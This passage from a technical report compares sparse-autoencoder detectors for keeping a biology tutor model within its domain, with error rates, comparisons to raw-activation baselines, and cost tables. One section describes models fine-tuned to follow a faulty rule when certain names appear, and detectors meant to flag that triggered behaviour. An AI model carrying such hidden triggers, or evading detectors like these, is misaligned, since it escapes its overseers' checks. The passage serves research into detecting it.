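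The SAE detector did worst on CLINC150, a set of requests with 150 narrow purposes, including banking queries and customer support. It had an AUROC of 0.739 and a false positive rate of 83% with the 2B model. Shaheen and Mendelson's explanation is that SAE latents represent fairly broad concepts, so many of the narrow purposes activate the same latents and produce similar transitions, which leaves the domain without a distinctive pattern.

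They consider this a basic limit of the approach, which a larger model only partly relieves. The 9B model reached 0.836 on CLINC150 but did worse than the 2B model on AG News, ROSTD and SNIPS, so greater capacity isn't a complete explanation. The CLINC150 domain is also very broad, and almost any detector that learns what is normal will struggle if nearly everything is normal. Biology is a more coherent domain, but a tutor that must accept cell biology and reject ecology might still have trouble, since the two share many concepts.

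Some apparent errors come from the labels. When Shaheen and Mendelson used business news as the domain, the science and technology articles that looked most like business were mainly about company finances, such as Intel's profits. With science and technology as the domain, the business articles that looked most in-domain were about software and telecoms. A developer would probably accept many of these articles.

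To explain each article's score, they also list the transitions that contributed most to it. But these are the transitions with the highest −log p, which are the least typical and raise the score, so they don't explain why the total was low. Some labels also look wrong, such as "electron interactions and superconductivity" for an article about Microsoft's messaging software. The latents might help a developer investigate a refusal, but their labels aren't reliable enough to give to a student as the reason for it.

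### Whether the SAE is necessary

A detector could use the raw activations instead of SAE latents. Shaheen and Mendelson tried this by recording the positions of the 32 largest numbers in each activation and modelling how these positions changed from layer to layer. The mean AUROC on AG News was 0.753, compared with about 0.91 for the same sequence model with SAE latents. This is a weak baseline because superposition spreads each feature over many positions, and keeping only the positions of the largest numbers discards most of the information.

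Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compared detectors more fairly, on a different problem. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. They trained the detectors on examples of the correct behaviour and tested whether they flagged the faulty behaviour. One detector counted active latents that had never been active in the correct examples, and another measured the Mahalanobis distance of the raw activations.

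On Llama 3.1 8B, the mean AUROC was 0.737 for the detector using SAE latents and 0.741 for the one using raw activations. The two also succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.99. Both were nearly perfect on addition, while detectors of all kinds averaged close to chance on questions about city populations. Johnston and colleagues conclude that most detectors based on activations make the same distinctions.

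The faulty answers were on the same subjects as the correct ones, so this experiment didn't test scoping. It still suggests that a developer should try Mahalanobis distance on raw activations before building a detector from SAEs. Yunis and colleagues tested probes that also used raw activations. These rejected over 90% of unfamiliar tasks, but they needed examples of other tasks to reject.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

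In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on in-distribution data, as a developer would for a domain filter, but they worked with image classifiers, not language models. The two classifiers, ViT-B/16 (a transformer) and ResNet-50 (an older type of network), sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1k, a standard image collection.

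The detector uses a separate TopK SAE trained at each of several layers. For each category, it stores the average of the latents over that category's training images. The classifier predicts a category for each new image, and the detector measures the cosine similarity between the image's latents and the stored average for that category. It averages this similarity over the layers and rejects the image if the average is too low.

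The tests used eight datasets with unfamiliar content, such as handwritten digits and COVID X-rays, and three with altered or unusual versions of ImageNet images. The results below are averages over the first eight. The false positive rate is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Classifier | Method | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
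| ViT-B/16 | SAE detector | 92.4% | 26.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Mahalanobis distance | 89.4% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-50 | SAE detector | 89.6% | 30.5% |
| ResNet-50 | VIM (best baseline) | 89.3% | 29.3% |

On average, the SAE detector had a clear advantage on the transformer and almost none on ResNet-50. Results varied widely between datasets. On the transformer, the detector accepted 3.5% of handwritten digits but 83.8% of images from SSB-Hard, whose categories are similar to those in ImageNet.

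Using several layers gave better results than using only the last one on every dataset, and the most useful layer varied. For example, Textures stood out most in earlier layers. Like the language model results, this suggests that a detector should use more than one layer. Widening the SAE beyond about 1,000 latents made little difference.

Karmacharya and colleagues consider the restriction to images their most significant limitation. Their method also needs categories within the domain, which a tutor could get by grouping biology questions into topics such as genetics and ecology. They do not test this on text.

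### What the error rates mean for 10,000 requests

Shaheen and Mendelson's one-step transition list had a mean false positive rate of 0.3902 at a true positive rate of 95%. If a tutor received 10,000 requests, of which 9,500 were about biology and 500 were not, how many the list would misclassify depends on which class counts as positive.

| Outcome | If out-of-domain is positive | If in-domain is positive |
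|---|---|---|
| Biology requests refused | 3,707 | 475 |
| Biology requests answered | 5,793 | 9,025 |
| Other requests refused | 475 | 305 |
| Other requests admitted | 25 | 195 |

Shaheen and Mendelson treat out-of-domain as the positive class when they report precision and when they describe missed out-of-domain articles as false negatives. Their false positive rate is therefore probably the share of in-domain articles flagged as out-of-domain, although they don't say so explicitly. Karmacharya and colleagues treat in-domain as the positive class, so the false positive rates in the two papers aren't comparable.

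On the first reading, the tutor refuses 39% of its legitimate questions and only about one refusal in nine is correct, which few companies would accept. The false positive rate varies a lot with the domain, though. With the 2B model, the probability score had a false positive rate of 17.6% on ROSTD, which would mean about 1,670 refused biology requests. On the easiest AG News subject, the rate was 3%, or 285 requests.

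A developer could also choose a different threshold, because setting one to catch exactly 95% of out-of-domain requests requires examples of them, and passive scoping is meant to work without such examples. With only biology requests, the developer would instead choose what share of those to refuse, perhaps 5%, and would not know what share of other requests gets through. On the first reading, that share can't be calculated from the published rates either.

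### Using a filter and a detector together

A domain filter and a detector fail in different ways, which is the main argument for using both. None of the experiments above combines them, so the comparison below is an inference from how each one works.

| | Filter alone | Detector alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical failure on an out-of-domain request | A wrong or garbled answer, or a useful one if the filter leaks | A fully competent answer if the detector misses it | A refusal, or a filtered answer if the detector misses it |
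| Effect on biology requests | Slightly worse answers to all of them | Refusal of some, normal answers to the rest | Refusal of some, slightly worse answers to the rest |
| Preparation | Training one domain SAE | Collecting domain examples, and SAEs if the score uses them | All of these |
| Extra computation | One SAE pass for every token | Scoring the prompt, possibly at every layer | Both, though refusals save the cost of an answer |

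Using the filter's reconstruction error as the detector's score takes almost no extra computation, because the system already computes x̂. But the detector and the filter would then tend to fail on the same requests. If the SAE reconstructs an out-of-domain legal question well, the question gets a low score and its content also passes through the filter.

As an invented example, suppose the detector admits 195 of the 500 out-of-domain requests, as in the second reading above, and the filter alone would allow useful answers to 100 of the 500. About 39 requests would then get useful answers if the two fail independently, but all 100 could if they fail on the same requests. A score that doesn't depend on the domain SAE, such as transitions between general latents or Mahalanobis distance, might fail on different requests than the filter, but the developer would have to measure the overlap.

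The transition detector needs activations from every layer of the original model, but a filter changes the activations at its own layer and all later ones. To use both, the system could first run the prompt without the filter, score it, and then rerun accepted prompts with the filter on. This roughly doubles the compute needed to process an accepted prompt, and the second run must not reuse stored results from the first. Scoring only the layers before the filter would take less compute but could miss signals that appear later in the model.
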